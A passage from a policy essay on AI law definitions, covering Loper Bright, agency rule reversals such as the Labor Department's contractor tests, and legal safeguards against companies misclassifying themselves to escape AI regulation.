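The US Supreme Court made it harder for agencies to update definitions in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). For forty years, when a federal statute was ambiguous, courts had to accept the responsible agency's reading if it was reasonable. Now judges decide the best reading themselves, and an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with electric motors. Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". In 2010 the department defined these as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower weren't small. The department won because the court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today a court would compare the two definitions and choose the one that better fits the statute.

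Suppose Congress covered any AI model that performs as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, and an agency published a new compute figure each year to show what that meant. If the statute didn't clearly authorise the agency to set the figure, a developer whose model was just above it could ask a judge to ignore the figure. Congress can prevent this by explicitly granting that power. A grant with almost no limits would face a different objection, because the Supreme Court has also become less willing to let Congress hand major policy decisions to agencies. The safest wording would probably name the factors the agency may consider and allow for new ones of the same kind.

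*Loper Bright* concerns federal agencies, while state courts follow their own rules. In August 2026 Colorado's attorney general proposed rules under the state's chatbot law, although the law didn't require any. According to Tobey and colleagues, under the proposal he would judge whether a company had taken "reasonable measures" to protect minors by considering what safeguards were available, how well they worked, and whether the company had tested, monitored and corrected its product and kept records. Public comment closed on October 26. No other state with a companion law has comparable guidance, so courts elsewhere may borrow Colorado's. The guidance would help a company that knows the law covers it, but the maker of a chatbot inside a flashcard app would still have to guess whether the law applied.

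### Five years of federal rules on contractors

A definition that an agency can easily change is also easy for the next government to reverse. The US Fair Labor Standards Act, which guarantees employees a minimum wage and overtime pay, has kept the same definition of employment for decades, but the Department of Labor has repeatedly changed how it interprets that definition.

| Date | What happened |
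|---|---|
| January 2021 | In President Trump's last weeks, the department issued a rule that gave most weight to two factors, control over the work and the worker's chance of profit or loss |
| May 2021 | President Biden's department withdrew the rule |
| March 2022 | A federal judge in Texas ruled the withdrawal unlawful, which restored the 2021 rule |
| March 2024 | A new rule took effect, with six factors and no fixed weights |
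| May 2025 | President Trump's department told its investigators to stop applying the 2024 rule while it reconsidered it |

After the last change, the 2024 rule still applied in workers' lawsuits, so a courier company could satisfy the department's investigators but lose to its couriers in court under a different test.

These reversals cost honest companies money, because each one meant new legal advice and possibly new contracts. They also encourage delay, because a company that dislikes the current rule can dispute it until the next election and hope for a better one. *Loper Bright* limits the effect of the reversals somewhat, since judges no longer have to accept either version, but it also makes the department's rules less useful to a company that wants to know how the law applies to it.

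The EU's arrangement offers some protection against reversals because the legislature fixed the basic idea of "high-impact capabilities" and the Commission can adjust only how to recognise them. New York's law on chatbots for minors lets the attorney general add to the list of banned features. A legislature worried about reversals could similarly let an agency extend a definition on its own but require a new law to narrow it, although outdated items would then pile up.

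### Checking a company's own classification

Legislators have several ways to stop a company from being the only judge of its own status.

| Safeguard | Where it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advance ruling | Honest companies near the line | Evasive companies won't ask |
| Anti-avoidance clause | Splitting, wrapping and other artificial arrangements | Courts may need proof of motive |
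| Classification by a regulator | A few large companies | Too much work for thousands of small ones |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Hidden facts, such as compute records | Adds little when the facts are public and the wording is vague |
| Penalty for misclassifying | Deliberate evasion | Weak if the chance of detection is low |

The American tax authority already gives advance rulings on whether a worker is an employee. Either the company or the worker can ask for one, though an answer usually takes at least six months. In a 2019 opinion letter, the Labor Department concluded that people who found work through an unnamed online platform were contractors. It withdrew the letter in 2021 and reinstated it in 2025, so a ruling can change when policy does. For chatbots, a ruling should hold only for the product the company described. If the study helper's maker got a ruling and then added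 the evening questions, it would have to apply again.

An anti-avoidance clause lets a court ignore steps that a company took to escape a definition. California's consumer privacy law has one, which tells courts to disregard the intermediate steps of a single plan designed to avoid the law. The EU's Digital Markets Act bars large platforms from splitting up their services to stay below its size thresholds. With such a clause in SB 53, a court could combine the training done by two companies if they had planned it together to stay below 10^26 operations. The clause would be less useful against distillation, which developers have good commercial reasons to use anyway.

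Under American tax law, courts also consider whether a transaction meaningfully changed the taxpayer's position apart from the tax saved, which reduces the need to prove motive. A court could apply the same test to a chatbot inside a flashcard app. If pupils hardly use the flashcards and the conversations are the same as before, adding the flashcards changed only the product's legal status. Nobody can be sure in advance how a court will apply a clause based on this test, which is a problem for honest companies because they often redesign products. A drafter can limit the uncertainty by naming the arrangements the clause covers.

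The European Commission itself decides which online platforms are large enough for the strictest duties under the Digital Services Act. The fashion retailer Zalando challenged its classification, arguing that only the roughly 30 million people who saw other sellers' products counted, which would put it below the 45 million threshold. In September 2025 an EU court ruled against Zalando because the company couldn't show which visitors had seen those products, so the Commission could count all 83 million. A regulator could classify frontier AI developers individually this way, but it could hardly do so for every shop that uses a customer support chatbot.

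SB 53's whistleblower protection is most useful when the facts are known only inside the company. An engineer, for example, may know that the company left a long training run out of its reported compute. But the law's special protection mainly covers employees who work on serious safety risks, so an accountant who noticed the missing run might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The IRS goes further by paying informants 15 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases.

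As the study helper example showed, a penalty deters a company only if it is large enough to make up for a low chance of being caught. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum under Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year, so an employer that saw a 2 percent chance of paying it would expect to lose about $11,000. California's penalties for misclassifying workers can be much larger, at $5,000 to $25,000 per violation. At $5,000 for each of 300,000 drivers, Uber would have owed $1.5 billion. But these penalties apply only to wilful misclassification, and a company with a plausible legal argument can say that it made an honest mistake.

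Tax law handles honest mistakes better by rewarding disclosure. The penalty for a transaction with no economic substance is 20 percent of the unpaid tax if the taxpayer disclosed the details and 40 percent if not. An AI law could similarly require any company near a definition's edge to file a short statement of why it falls outside, with higher penalties for those that file nothing. A New York employer, for example, would have to state that its software's score counts for 30 percent and the interview for 40 percent. The city could check that claim against the employer's records, and an inspector could enforce the filing rule against an employer that used ranking software and filed nothing.
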